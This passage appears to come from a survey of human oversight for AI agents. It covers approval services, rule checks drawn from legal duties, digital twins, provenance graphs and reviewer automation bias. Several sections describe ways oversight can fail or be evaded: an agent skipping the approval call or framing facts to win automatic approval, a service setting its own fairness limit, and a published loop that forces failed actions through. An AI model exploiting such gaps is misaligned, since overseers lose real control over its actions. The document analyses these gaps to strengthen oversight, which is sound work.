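The agent sends the service its proposed action, the relevant facts and a "rubric", the criteria for deciding whether a person or the system should approve the action. The service either answers automatically or finds the right person to answer. The agent can check repeatedly for the answer or give the service an address to send it to. Checking repeatedly is somewhat inefficient, but it works for an agent on a local machine that outside systems can't contact.

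The main advantage of a shared approval service over separate checks in each application is consistency. If the shop has three agents that spend money, and each has its own approval code, the shop has to make three changes to set a new limit, and somebody may forget one. With a shared service, the shop changes the limit once. When a manager leaves, the shop updates the role instead of every workflow that named her. The service also keeps all the decisions in one place, so an auditor can compare how reviewers treat different agents.

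The design has a serious gap, however, because the agent itself has to call the service. If it doesn't, its action gets no review and the service has no record of it. Cheng and Cheng also let the caller supply the facts and the criteria, so a mistaken agent could describe a risky refund in a way that earns automatic approval. Whether oversight should be separate from the system is disputed more widely, but these weaknesses have practical remedies. The payment tool can refuse any refund without a signed, single-use approval from the service, much like Prifti and colleagues' tokens. The service can look up the order itself, which the design allows, and the shop can keep the criteria where agents can't change them.

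If a shared service fails, every agent's gated work either stops or, with a careless default, goes ahead unchecked. A mistake in one rule affects every workflow that uses it.

Cheng and Cheng hope that the collected decisions will show where agents need less supervision. If people keep approving the same kind of action, the organisation might automate it. It should first check a random sample of the approvals for errors, because repeated approvals are weak evidence if reviewers have stopped reading. Cheng and Cheng present a design but report no trial, so nobody yet knows whether such a service improves decisions or how it performs under heavy use.

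### Turning a legal duty into a rule

The shop chose its €450 limit for business reasons. SARC starts from legal and contractual duties and turns each one into a rule that software can apply while an agent works. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and the constraints are Besanson's contribution. Each constraint has a source, a class, a test, a place where the software applies the test, and a response.

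Besanson works through Article 14 of the EU AI Act for an agent that places purchase orders:

1. The Article requires that people can oversee the system effectively and override its output.
2. The organisation decides that, for this agent, a manager must approve large orders.
3. The test becomes "the action creates a purchase order, and the amount is at least €50,000".
4. The software applies the test before the order goes out and holds any match for up to 600 seconds.
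5. If a manager approves, the order goes ahead. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses it.

The organisation chooses the €50,000 and the ten minutes at the second step, and Article 14 contains neither figure. That choice is a matter of legal interpretation, which no software can settle. The example also fits the law poorly, since ordinary company purchasing is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. Besanson states that following SARC does not certify compliance, and that a system can apply the wrong rule and still leave a perfect record of doing so.

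If a manager edits an order instead of approving it, the software applies all the rules again to the new version, because a manager who changes the supplier may pick one that another rule forbids.

SARC also treats the reviewers' capacity as part of the rule. Besanson uses queueing theory to estimate how long a request waits, and the wait grows steeply as reviewers get close to being busy all the time. If the wait is longer than the action can safely be held, the organisation needs more reviewers, fewer requests or a ban on the action. In Besanson's simulation, two reviewers take six minutes on average and are busy only 42% of the time. But the model assumes that review times vary widely, so about 19% of reviews would last longer than ten minutes even if a manager started at once, and the software would refuse those orders. A designer should therefore compare the time limit with the slowest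 reviews as well as the average wait.

The simulation consisted of 50 runs of 1,000 invented orders each. When the software checked orders only afterwards, about 27 orders over the limit went out per run. SARC stopped them all, but so did a simple rule in the workflow code and a general policy engine. SARC had 89.5% fewer breaches of a softer spending limit than the policy engine, because Besanson had given SARC, but not the policy engine, a rule for slowing down purchases. Besanson acknowledges that the same rule would probably have helped the policy engine as much. When the tests missed 10% of violations and the enforcement failed 5% of the time, between three and four large orders per run got past SARC. The simulation doesn't include managers who approve the wrong order.

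SARC and the language of Prifti and colleagues could work together. SARC traces a rule back to the duty behind it, and a signed token would let the purchasing tool verify that the check happened. Someone still has to keep the rule in line with the law. Besanson recommends giving each rule an owner, a record of who approved it, a start date and a history of changes, because a court or regulator may read the same Article differently a few years later.

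## Using digital twins to test an action before approval

The online shop's reviewer knows that approving a €500 refund will immediately take €500 out of the account. An operator approving a new pump setting in a chemical plant can't tell its effect from the request, because the change alters pressures and temperatures further down the line. Even if no agent can skip the checkpoint, the operator may be guessing. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, kept up to date with live data. People or software can test an action on the model before anyone approves it, which can replace some of the guesswork with a prediction.

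### What counts as a twin

Companies also use the name for dashboards and ordinary simulations. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, separate the real thing from its relatives by the direction in which data moves:

| | From the real system to the model | From the model to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | Someone updates the model by hand | Nothing |
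| Digital shadow | Live sensor data | Nothing |
| Digital twin | Live sensor data | Settings or commands |

A plain simulation belongs in the first row. It may predict the effect of a pump setting very well, but only for the tank levels someone entered last month. A digital shadow receives current levels but sends nothing back to the plant.

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also treats two-way interaction as central, and adds that a twin must be able to predict. For a reviewer, the prediction and the current data matter more than the return path to the physical system. An operator could test a setting on a digital shadow, which receives data from the physical system but doesn't automatically send changes back, as long as it has a good forecasting model. The operator could then enter the approved value by hand. If the return path is automatic, the designer has to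 add an approval step, or the twin's output will take effect without anyone approving it.

*The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) ranks digital twins from level 0 to level 5 by what they can do. A level 3 twin makes forecasts, while a level 4 twin compares options and recommends one. For example, a model of a patient simulates several doses, and a doctor chooses among them. A level 5 twin acts on its own, as an automatic insulin system does. Levels 3 and 4 therefore suit an approval gate, while level 5 leaves people with an off switch at most.

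### From proposal to approval

With a gate, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as raising a pump from 60% to 80% power, along with some alternatives.
2. The software copies the plant's current state into the twin and runs each option there.
3. Fixed rules compare the predictions with limits such as the maximum pressure, and reject any option that breaks one.
4. The reviewer sees the predicted result of each remaining option beside the result of doing nothing.
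5. The reviewer approves an option, changes it or refuses them all. A changed option goes back to step 2.
6. The software checks that the plant's state still matches the one it tested, and then sends the approved action.

The last check guards against the problem that Peng and Wu found with spending approvals, where the facts change while a person is deciding.

A simulation can predict an action's effects more accurately than the agent can, though asking the agent may seem simpler. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, compared a language model's temperature forecasts for a small heater with a numerical solution of the heater's equations. The forecast was 0.09 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. In some cases the model ignored heat loss, and in others it treated the whole period as a single step. Newer models would probably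 do better, but a simulation also gives the reviewer a prediction that doesn't come from the agent whose proposal is under review.

### Agents joined to industrial twins

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that follows this sequence closely and leaves the decision to a person. MAKA helps engineers correct the machining of titanium rotor blades. A thin blade bends as the tool cuts it, and the tool wears, so the finished surface departs from the design. One agent divides up the engineer's request. A second runs fixed analysis programs instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and a third looks up published machining research. A fourth, the critic, checks that the proposal is physically plausible, within safety bounds and traceable to its evidence. It sends weak proposals back or escalates them. An engineer reviews the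 rest before anyone programs the machine.

The researchers gave MAKA scans of 16 blades and simulations of the cutting. It proposed changes to the tool's path, then to speed and feed, and then changes to allow for wear. In the twin, the predicted deviation fell from around a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth over most of the blade. The researchers didn't cut a blade with these corrections. The simulated errors matched the scanned ones more closely in location than in size, so Hoang and colleagues call the twin a "directional guide". An engineer can reasonably use it to learn where a blade bends most, but shouldn't count on a real blade's deviation falling to a thousandth of an inch.

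They also tested the critic by removing some of the hints about which analyses a question needed. With the critic, the average score for choosing the right analyses rose from 0.29 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Even with the critic, some proposals would still rest on the wrong analyses, so the engineer needs to see which ones ran. The experiments tested the agents and their tools, but not engineers' approval decisions.

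*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. Operators of a test rig and its digital twin ask GPT-4o questions in ordinary language. The model answers from the operating data and advises the operators, who decide what to do.

Other systems test and revise actions without a person. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a simulated plant module that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. The simulated fault was a clogged pipe, and the remedy was to raise the pump's power. An agent proposed valve and pump settings, the digital twin ran them, and a script checked the result. If the settings failed, another agent revised them. GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions and needed one revision when it was given a plain-text description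 of the plant. When it was given the plant's simulation code instead, it took 12 and needed six revisions. The three actions it missed were all pump actions, the kind that clears the fault.

Gill and colleagues write that if the agents can't find a valid action in time, a safety system should take over by shutting down the plant or calling for manual intervention. But in their published algorithm, when the agents run out of revisions, the software sends the last action to the plant anyway, in a step labelled "Force execution". This did no harm because the plant was a simulation, but if a builder copied the algorithm into a real plant, a bad action could fail the test and still be carried out.

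Vyas and Mercangöz ran a similar loop on a laboratory rig with two heaters, one cooled by a fan, and on the rig's twin. The agent had to hold the average temperature steady. Their general design hands control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator if no action passes. In the heater experiment, however, the software applied the best action available after a fixed number of attempts, so no person made the decision there either. On the real rig, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for a conventional controller. Models have improved a great deal since, but designers still have to decide what should happen when every proposal fails.

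In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) places the digital twin between the agents and the machines. The twin gives the agents the current state and turns their output into operations. Xia reports high rates of correct commands in prototypes, but concludes that the approach depends on precise digital representations and that people are still needed in safety-critical conditions.

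### What an industry body asks for

The Digital Twin Consortium, a trade group with over 200 members, published a set of requirements in February 2026. In the summary by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, there are five:

- **Reproducible context.** The organisation can restore the full state in which an agent made a decision.
- **Hard limits.** No path through the software lets an agent break a critical rule, such as a maximum dose.
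- **Validation before execution.** The agent proposes, and a separate component checks the proposal before anything happens.
- **Complete audit trails.** The organisation can quickly find every decision a given rule affected, and the alternatives the agent considered.
- **Central policy updates.** One change to a rule reaches every agent.

Ten "laws" accompany them. One requires immediate human override and a safe fallback to simpler controls, and another ties the level of autonomy to human roles and approvals.

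None of the five requirements calls for a person to approve an action, so an organisation that wants an approval gate has to add it. The mixing plant's loop could meet the third requirement if it stopped forcing failed actions through. The Consortium's working group produced the document, but a disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own, and the lead author works for XMPro, a software vendor. The document states that twins already do this work in hospitals, factories and power plants, but gives no cases or failure rates. It concedes that twins aren't the only possible solution, and the approval tokens and rule checks described earlier could meet several of the requirements.

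### When the margin is too small

A check that reports only "within limits" doesn't show how close the prediction is to the limit. In a hypothetical plant, a reactor must stay below 80 °C. An agent proposes cutting the cooling water flow to save energy, and the twin predicts the peak temperature for three sizes of cut. When the plant compared 50 earlier predictions with the actual temperatures, the errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and were roughly normally distributed.

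If T is the predicted peak and σ the standard deviation of the error, the chance that the real peak exceeds the limit is

1 − Φ((80 − T) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Cut in cooling | Predicted peak | Margin | Chance of exceeding 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79 °C | 1 °C | 31% |
| 20% | 76 °C | 4 °C | 2.3% |
| 10% | 73 °C | 7 °C | 0.02% |

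All three options pass a rule that the predicted peak must be below 80 °C. For the largest cut, though, that result would be wrong almost one time in three, so it gives the reviewer little reason to approve. If the plant accepts a risk of one in 1,000 per action, the margin must be at least 3.1 standard deviations, or 6.2 °C. The rule should then reject any predicted peak above 73.8 °C, which leaves only the smallest cut. The reviewer could approve that cut, wait for the new measurements and run the twin again before going further.

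Even this is optimistic, because fifty comparisons can't establish a risk of one in 1,000. If none of them was off by more than 6.2 °C, we can rule out only rates of larger errors above about 6%, by the same rule of three that applied to the Utah prescriptions. The comparisons also come from ordinary operation, and the twin may be less accurate for an unusual action, which is when the reviewer most needs it. The reactor should keep an automatic shutdown that doesn't depend on the twin.

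### Stale data, missing effects and borrowed trust

Suppose the reactor's temperature feed freezes while the reactor warms by 3 °C, raising the peak by the same amount. The screen still shows a predicted peak of 76 °C for the 20% cut, but the true margin is 1 °C and the risk has risen from 2.3% to 31%.

A twin can also fall behind the real process even when the sensors work, because deciding takes time. The language model took an average of 34 seconds to choose an action on the heater rig, compared with 12 seconds on the twin. The researchers could pause the twin while the model worked, but the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the readings drifted from the expected values. This led to more revisions and further delay. A human reviewer who needs five minutes creates a larger gap. For a fast process, the twin's prediction should start from the expected state of the process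 at the time of approval, and the reviewer needs to see how old the data is.

Other errors come from how the twin was built. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build twins of 16 production processes from an Australian food manufacturer's documents. This took about five minutes per process, compared with 32 by hand. At three checkpoints, an operator chooses which process to model, checks the diagram, and decides which sensor belongs to which step when that is unclear. The last decision matters most. In one process, either of two temperature readings could have belonged to the sterilisation step, and a twin with the wrong one would still show plausible numbers.

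When the researchers turned off the system's questions to the operator, it connected 15 of 20 ambiguous readings wrongly. With the questions on, it made no such errors, but only because it left all 20 to the operator, and the study didn't measure how often operators would choose correctly. Even with the questions on, the system made 32 connections to the wrong cooker without asking, because the documents didn't specify which of two cookers each process used.

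Effects that the twin doesn't model are harder to notice, because none of its readings look wrong. When an engineer asked MAKA for the settings with the least bending, it found them in the simulation results and added a warning that the higher speed could wear out the tool and that less bending doesn't guarantee a better finish. A reviewer who saw only the bending figures would have had no reason to question the settings. Beside each prediction, the designer should list the effects that the twin leaves out.

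A reviewer may also trust the simulation as readily as they would have trusted the agent. Lam and colleagues list misread outputs and overreliance on automation among the risks of twins. A temperature curve can be more persuasive than an agent's assurance. The twin's test may also not be independent of the agent. In the mixing plant, the agent's description of the plant came from the same twin that tested its proposals. If that twin had the wrong pipe layout, the agent could propose an action that suits the wrong layout, and the action would pass the test.

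### Replaying a decision under changed conditions

A digital twin can represent a non-physical thing, such as a process, as well as a machine, according to *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reviewing decisions after they are made, rather than testing actions before approval. The system records how an agent reached a decision so that a reviewer can replay it later and see what would have changed it.

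For example, two purchasing runs that both end in "approve" look the same in a log of final answers. In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, the budget check succeeds, and an authorised manager signs. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out, and somebody informally overrides the procedure.

DNative-Twin stores each decision as a graph, a set of linked records of what the agent saw, which tools and rules it used, and who authorised the result. The software copies that state into an isolated twin, where nothing can place a real order, and replays the decision. It then runs the decision again with one condition changed and compares the two runs. A difference is benign if the same evidence, rules and authority still support the same kind of outcome, and material if one of these changes. It is critical if the new run breaks a requirement, such as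 a mandatory review, and unresolved if there is too little evidence to tell.

The reviewer also has to choose how tools behave in the replay. Reusing the budget tool's recorded response shows whether the agent would make the same decision given the same information. Querying a read-only copy of the current budget shows what the agent would do now. Simulating a timeout shows how it handles a failure.

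In a constructed case, Pang and colleagues added a high-risk alert about the supplier, and the replay recommended escalation instead of approval. They then removed the manager's authority, and the request stalled because the process had no alternative approver. A company could use a replay to find that gap before the manager goes on leave.

The experiments used real business records, mostly of travel permits, but the records contained no agent decisions, so the researchers added them. They replayed 50 cases 30 times each under fixed settings and got the same result every time. In another test, they made 42 changes that should have mattered and 27 that shouldn't have. The system detected 36 of the 42 and raised no false alarms. It missed six changes that each raised an amount from 50,000 to 50,001, just over the limit in the rule, because the detector reacted only from 55,000. A detector needs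 to use the exact limit in the rule, since people who want to avoid a review will stay close to it.

Replays with commercial language models were less stable. When the researchers gave a model the same case five times, the rate of exact repeats ranged from 70% to 96%, depending on the model and the set of cases. A reviewer should therefore replay a decision several times before blaming a changed condition for a different answer. Because of this variation, a language model alone would not satisfy the first of the Consortium's laws, which requires the same validated action whenever the state is the same.

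The most useful result is a failure. The researchers made a tool time out in 40 cases, and a comparison based only on the graph labelled every one benign. Nothing in the graph recorded the state of the tool, so the comparison had nothing from which to work out the effect. They then ran a larger test of 300 cases, 90 of which deserved the label "unresolved", and added information in stages:

| Information available | Unresolved cases recognised |
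|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 |
| Graph and recorded tool state | 60 of 90 |
| Graph, tool state and results of verification checks | 90 of 90 |

The researchers supplied the verification results themselves, so the perfect score shows how useful such results are once a system has them, but not that a working system could obtain them. The 300 cases included no critical ones, and no reviewers took part. A practical remedy for the failure is to record each tool's version, output and any timeout when the agent calls it. A reviewer can't recover that information from a replay months later. If it is missing, the software should label the case unresolved and pass it to a person.

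## Using knowledge graphs to record evidence and authority

A reviewer can replay a decision in a system like DNative-Twin only if software recorded the evidence and the approval at the time. In the online shop, the order is in a database, the customer's photo in an email, the reviewer's answer in a chat program and the refund policy in a document. An auditor who wants to know why the shop paid a €500 refund has to match these up by hand. A knowledge graph stores these facts as linked statements, which software can query and check against rules.

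### One refund as linked statements

Each statement has three parts: a subject, a link and an object. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a €500 refund for a lamp that arrived broken, and Eva, the reviewer on duty, approves it. The graph could contain these statements:

| Question | Subject | Link | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Refund 88 | proposed by | Refund agent |
| On what evidence? | Drafting of refund 88 | used | Order 5512 |
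| | Drafting of refund 88 | used | Customer's photo |
| Who approved it? | Refund 88 | approved by | Eva |
| Under what authority? | Eva | acted on behalf of | The shop |
| | Eva's part in the approval | had role | Refund reviewer |
| | Eva's part in the approval | had plan | Refund policy, version 3 |

The links for evidence and authority come from *PROV-O* (2013), a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for recording where things came from. It has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as the photo. An activity, such as drafting the refund, happens over a period of time. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Eva, the shop and the AI system are all agents, and narrower classes separate people, organisations and software.

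PROV-O has no terms for proposing or approving, so the shop has to define those two links itself. "Acted on behalf of" records that Eva was given authority, but not the limits of that authority. If she may approve refunds only up to €1,000, the policy linked to her approval has to include that limit.

An auditor can follow the links in either direction, for example from version 3 of the policy to every refund approved under it. An ordinary database can hold the same links, but shared standards for knowledge graphs make it easier to combine records from several systems.

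### A rule for high-impact actions

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is W3C's standard language for rules that a graph must satisfy. The shop might want this rule: *a high-impact action must have a recorded proposer and at least one approver, every approver must be a person, and no approver may be the proposer.* In SHACL, it looks like this:

```
ex:HighImpactRule
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:HighImpactAction ;
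    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:proposedBy ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
    ] ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:approvedBy ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:class prov:Person ;
        sh:disjoint ex:proposedBy ;
    ] .
```

The prefix "sh" marks SHACL's own terms, "prov" marks PROV-O's, and "ex" marks terms the shop defined. The target class selects the actions to check, and each property block follows one link. The minimum count requires at least one value, the class constraint requires every approver to be a person, and "disjoint" requires that no approver is also a proposer. Without the first block, an action with no recorded proposer would pass the "disjoint" test, because there would be nobody to compare the approver with.

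A program called a validator applies the rule and produces a report. For each failure, the report identifies the action, the link and the broken condition. Here is how the rule handles several cases:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes, and Eva approves | Passes |
| The agent proposes, and nobody approves | Fails: no approver |
| The agent proposes, and a second AI system approves | Fails: approver is not a person |
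| Eva proposes and approves | Fails: approver is the proposer |
| Eva proposes from one account and approves from another, and the graph treats the accounts as two people | Passes |
| The agent proposes, and Eva approves without opening the photo | Passes |
| Nobody labels the refund as high-impact | The rule doesn't apply |

The rule works well when a fact is missing, but it can't detect a false one. If a colleague gives the approval from Eva's account, the graph records it as a valid approval by Eva. A statement that her approval "used" the photo would be weak evidence that she looked at it, because software would probably add the statement whenever the photo appeared on her screen.

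The last case in the table is the easiest to overlook because the validator reports no problem. The agent shouldn't choose the label. Ordinary code can attach it to every refund above €450, and the July working draft of SHACL 1.2 includes rules that derive new statements from existing ones (W3C, 2026).

The validator also reports failures without blocking the refund. As with Prifti and colleagues' tokens, the rule is enforced only if the payment tool rejects any refund without a passing report.

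### Checking compliance by machine

An organisation with many legal and internal duties would need many such rules. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) describes a way to produce and combine them. Each block contains a set of duties, the vocabulary for describing them, the SHACL rules, the evidence required and links to its origin.

The process has four steps:

1. A compliance engineer writes each duty as a structured record that states what it applies to, what must be present, any threshold and how serious a breach is. Someone approves the record.
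2. A compiler translates the record into SHACL. The same record always produces the same rule.
3. The AI service writes a small evidence graph for every decision.
4. The organisation selects a profile, meaning a set of blocks, and a validator checks the evidence against it.

As in SARC, people interpret the law in the first step, and the software can't catch a mistaken interpretation.

They tested the design on an AI system that divides computing time between research groups. Five rules covered logging and the origin of each decision. Five more covered explanations and fairness, including a limit on the disparity between two groups. If the groups receive a and b hours, the disparity is

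|a − b| / max(a, b)

An allocation of 100 hours and 70 hours has a disparity of 30%, so it would break a limit of 20%.

The researchers ran 24 checks on evidence they had written by hand. A decision without an explanation failed the two profiles for the EU but passed those for the US and China, with no change to the AI service. In a second set of tests with three separate faults, the accountability profile found one, the fairness profile found the other two, and the combined profile found all three. Median check times ranged from about 15 to 62 milliseconds, depending on the profile, and the slowest check took 270 milliseconds.

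These results show that, in one setting, the rules detect the faults they describe, but not that a decision passing the EU profile complies with EU law. None of the ten rules requires a person's approval, so the shop would have to add its own rule for that as another block.

The fairness rule also has a weakness that a builder could easily copy. It takes its limit from the decision's own evidence graph, which the AI service writes. A service that recorded a limit of 90% could give one group 100 hours and the other 11 and still pass. The organisation should keep the limit where the service can't change it.

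### Deciding which facts may enter

A validator can't help much if the graph is full of wrong facts that have the right form. This is a particular risk when language models extract the facts from documents. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, put a decision between extraction and storage. Their system, MAGG, gives every proposed fact one of five outcomes:

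| Outcome | What happens to the fact |
|---|---|
| Approve | It enters the graph |
| Revise | It enters in a corrected form |
| Auto-approve | It enters automatically |
| Escalate | It waits for a later approval |
| Reject | It stays out |

MAGG assigns each fact to one or more subject areas, and a language model acting as the "domain expert" for each area compares the fact with the source text and with facts already in the graph. An audit log records the decision and the reason. The experiments therefore tested automated review. An organisation that wants human oversight would have to send at least the escalated facts to a person.

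The researchers compared four ways of admitting facts from 100 scientific documents, using GPT-5 throughout. They scored the results against a benchmark of facts that people had marked in the same documents:

| Method | Facts admitted | Admitted facts that match the benchmark | Benchmark facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert everything extracted | 2,881 | 6.6% | 27.1% |
| Attach and check source text first | 2,912 | 6.7% | 27.7% |
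| One general AI reviewer | 1,599 | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| MAGG | 1,077 | 12.9% | 19.9% |

There are few matches, partly because the scoring requires exact agreement and the benchmark omits many true facts. People therefore judged 120 facts against the source text without knowing which method had admitted them. They found full or partial support for 34 of 40 facts that only MAGG had admitted, and for 25 of 40 that only the first method had admitted. All 20 facts that MAGG had revised had support, which suggests that reviewers should be able to correct facts as well as reject them.

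MAGG's graph was cleaner but less complete, and building it took about 2.7 times as much language-model text per document. For a reviewer at a checkpoint, missing facts may matter as much as false ones. If the graph rejected a true report of a supplier's bankruptcy, the reviewer would see no warning and might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. The screen should therefore let reviewers see rejected and waiting facts.

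Automatic approval can also let most facts through the checkpoint without review. Suppose a graph receives 1,000 proposed facts a day and auto-approves 900 of them. If 3% of those are false, 27 false facts enter the graph each day, and any of them may later appear as evidence for a payment. The human check of MAGG's output didn't separate auto-approved facts from the rest, so we can't tell from it whether they were less reliable.

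The graph should at least record automatic approvals as automatic. The shop's SHACL rule will stop a high-impact action that no person approved if the software enters itself as the approver, but not if it enters the name of whoever was on duty. Accurate records also let an auditor count how many approvals came from people and notice if their share is shrinking.

### Recording how a person contested a proposal

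An approval by a real person may still show very little about what that person did. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) propose breaking a decision into separate arguments that a data steward, the employee responsible for a set of data, can accept, reject, change or add to. The system records each action with the evidence and the result.

In their invented example, an air-conditioning unit has broken down, and the company has to record why. One candidate is a drifting temperature sensor, and the other is a loose linkage on a damper, a flap that controls airflow. AI agents submit arguments about the sensor, each with a source and a starting score:

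| Argument about the sensor | Effect | Starting score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contains a temperature fault code | Supports | 0.70 |
| The claim shows that a technician replaced the sensor | Supports | 0.65 |
| A service bulletin mentions sensor drift | Supports | 0.80 |
| The damper received commands but didn't move | Challenges | 0.75 |
| The bulletin covers different serial numbers | Challenges | 0.75 |

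The software then adjusts each score for the arguments around it. If τ is an argument's starting score, S the total strength of the arguments on its side and A the total strength of those against it, its new strength is

σ(τ + 0.3S − 0.3A)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the fault code, the first calculation is σ(0.70 + 0.3 × 1.45 − 0.3 × 1.50), or 0.665. The software repeats the calculation ten times, until the strengths settle. A candidate's margin is the total strength of its supporting arguments minus that of the challenging ones.

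At first the sensor ranks above the linkage, by 0.907 to 0.839. The steward rejects the bulletin because it doesn't cover this unit, and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't clear the fault. The sensor's margin falls to −1.016, the linkage now ranks first, and the steward authorises the result. The record keeps the rejected argument and the steward's reason for rejecting it, so a later engineer can see that someone checked the serial number.

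There is little reason to trust the scores themselves. Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting values to create a close contest, and they warn that the first two arguments come from the same claim record. Treating them as one argument with a score of 0.70 would cut the sensor's original margin from 0.907 to about zero, and the linkage would have won before the steward did anything. The ranking therefore depends on how the agents happen to divide up the evidence.

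The record is the more useful part of the proposal, but it helps only when the steward contests something. A steward who authorises the first result without reading the arguments leaves little more evidence of review than someone who clicks "approve". Requiring a reason for each authorisation would help a little, but stewards can paste the same reason every time.

Most of the design is still a proposal. The working software handles one sensor-labelling decision on synthetic data, and a second edit to an argument overwrites the first, so the software doesn't keep a full history. Akhtar and Freeman propose a log whose entries nobody can change or delete, and a further check before a decision becomes a precedent for similar cases. They haven't measured whether stewards make better decisions this way or how much longer the work takes.

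### Finding decisions that rested on bad data

*Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (Chethan, 2026) shows how linked records could help an organisation find decisions that relied on evidence later found to be faulty. The study joins simulated data from 11 factory systems and links each decision to its evidence, the action it triggered and the outcome.

In one scenario, an inspection finds that the surface of an aluminium wing part is too rough, and at 10:15 someone decides to have it reworked. A sensor had recorded a temperature spike in the cutting machine at 09:44. An auditor can't assume that the decision-maker knew about the spike, because the reading may have reached the graph after 10:15. Chethan's design therefore stores both when each fact was true in the factory and when the system recorded it.

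To find decisions with faulty evidence, a query joins two sets of records:

1. It lists every decision with the evidence linked to it.
2. It lists every record that failed a SHACL check, with the reason.
3. It returns the decisions whose evidence appears in both lists.

The join works because the decision and the validation report use the same identifier for the same record. If an inspection report turned out to lack a required severity rating, the query would find every decision that relied on that report and who made each one.

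On the simulated data, the query found no such decisions. Chethan takes this as confirmation that the workflow validates evidence before recording a decision, but the result only weakly supports that, because the query would also return nothing if someone had deleted the validation reports or failed to link the decisions to their evidence. A better test would attach a faulty record to a decision and check whether the query finds it.

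Chethan also removed the four capabilities (validation, PROV-O records, time versions and decision records) one at a time. Each removal broke three of the six test queries. This follows from the design, which has one query for each pair of capabilities, so three queries depend on each capability. The result shows that the queries need the joined data, but it doesn't show that the answers would help an auditor.

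An organisation would need to change two details before relying on the query. As published, it doesn't compare the time of the decision with the time of the failed check, so it can't distinguish a decision-maker who ignored a known fault from one who couldn't have known about it. Also, when a record changes, the design redirects its PROV-O link to the latest import, so an auditor might see the source of the current version instead of the source of the version used for the decision.

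A failed SHACL check usually means a record is incomplete or has the wrong form, so a complete inspection report with a wrong measurement would pass. If the shop discovers that a customer sent the same photo of a broken lamp with several orders, a person has to mark the photo as false. The same kind of query can then find every refund that relied on it.

### Keeping the graph current

Authority changes more often than most evidence does. If Eva moves to another department in June and nobody updates the graph, it will still list her as a refund reviewer in July. But deleting the role would make her approvals in May appear to lack authority. The role needs a start date and an end date, and the software has to check what authority she had when she gave each approval.

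Written procedures also drift away from what people do. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) argue that a company's recorded knowledge can differ widely from its actual practice and needs repeated checking. Their position paper doesn't measure how large the gap usually is. Any agent that takes BPMN models or a graph as context may follow an approval route that staff have abandoned. Each part of the graph needs an owner with time to compare it with what staff actually do.

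Some of the necessary facts may never have been written down. In *AGENT-O*, Li and Tao (2026) developed a vocabulary for describing healthcare agents, including where people review, override or take over from them. They used a language model to assess 279 papers about such agents, and 82.8% reported governance and safety incompletely, while 25.8% reported evaluation incompletely. The papers weren't a systematic sample, and hospitals may hold details that researchers left out. Still, someone building a graph from published descriptions would often have to ask the developers who reviews what. Li and Tao also caution that their framework, including its SHACL checks, doesn't assess whether an agent is good or ready for use.

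The record of authority also contains personal data. Chethan points out that a former employee might ask a company to erase their name from its decisions, while industry rules may require the company to keep those decisions for 10 to 15 years. Chethan suggests replacing names with role labels, such as "second-shift quality engineer", and keeping the names in a separate, restricted table. Role labels could break the shop's rule about proposers and approvers, because two reviewers with the same label would look like one person, and one reviewer who worked two shifts would look like two. A random code for each person would protect their name and still let the validator tell people apart.

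## Designing the reviewer's screen and job

The online shop's records can show that Eva approved a €500 refund, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. That depends on what she sees before she decides and on what the rest of her workday is like. In experiments with AI agents, people miss many errors even when they are looking for them.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect even people who check the machine's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants still left the defect in place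 in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked more than they had to, but they often checked the wrong thing. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. The study had no group working without an agent, so it can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of finding bugs. The radiologists in the EDPS's briefing, who became less accurate when the AI suggestions were wrong, are a clearer example of automation bias.

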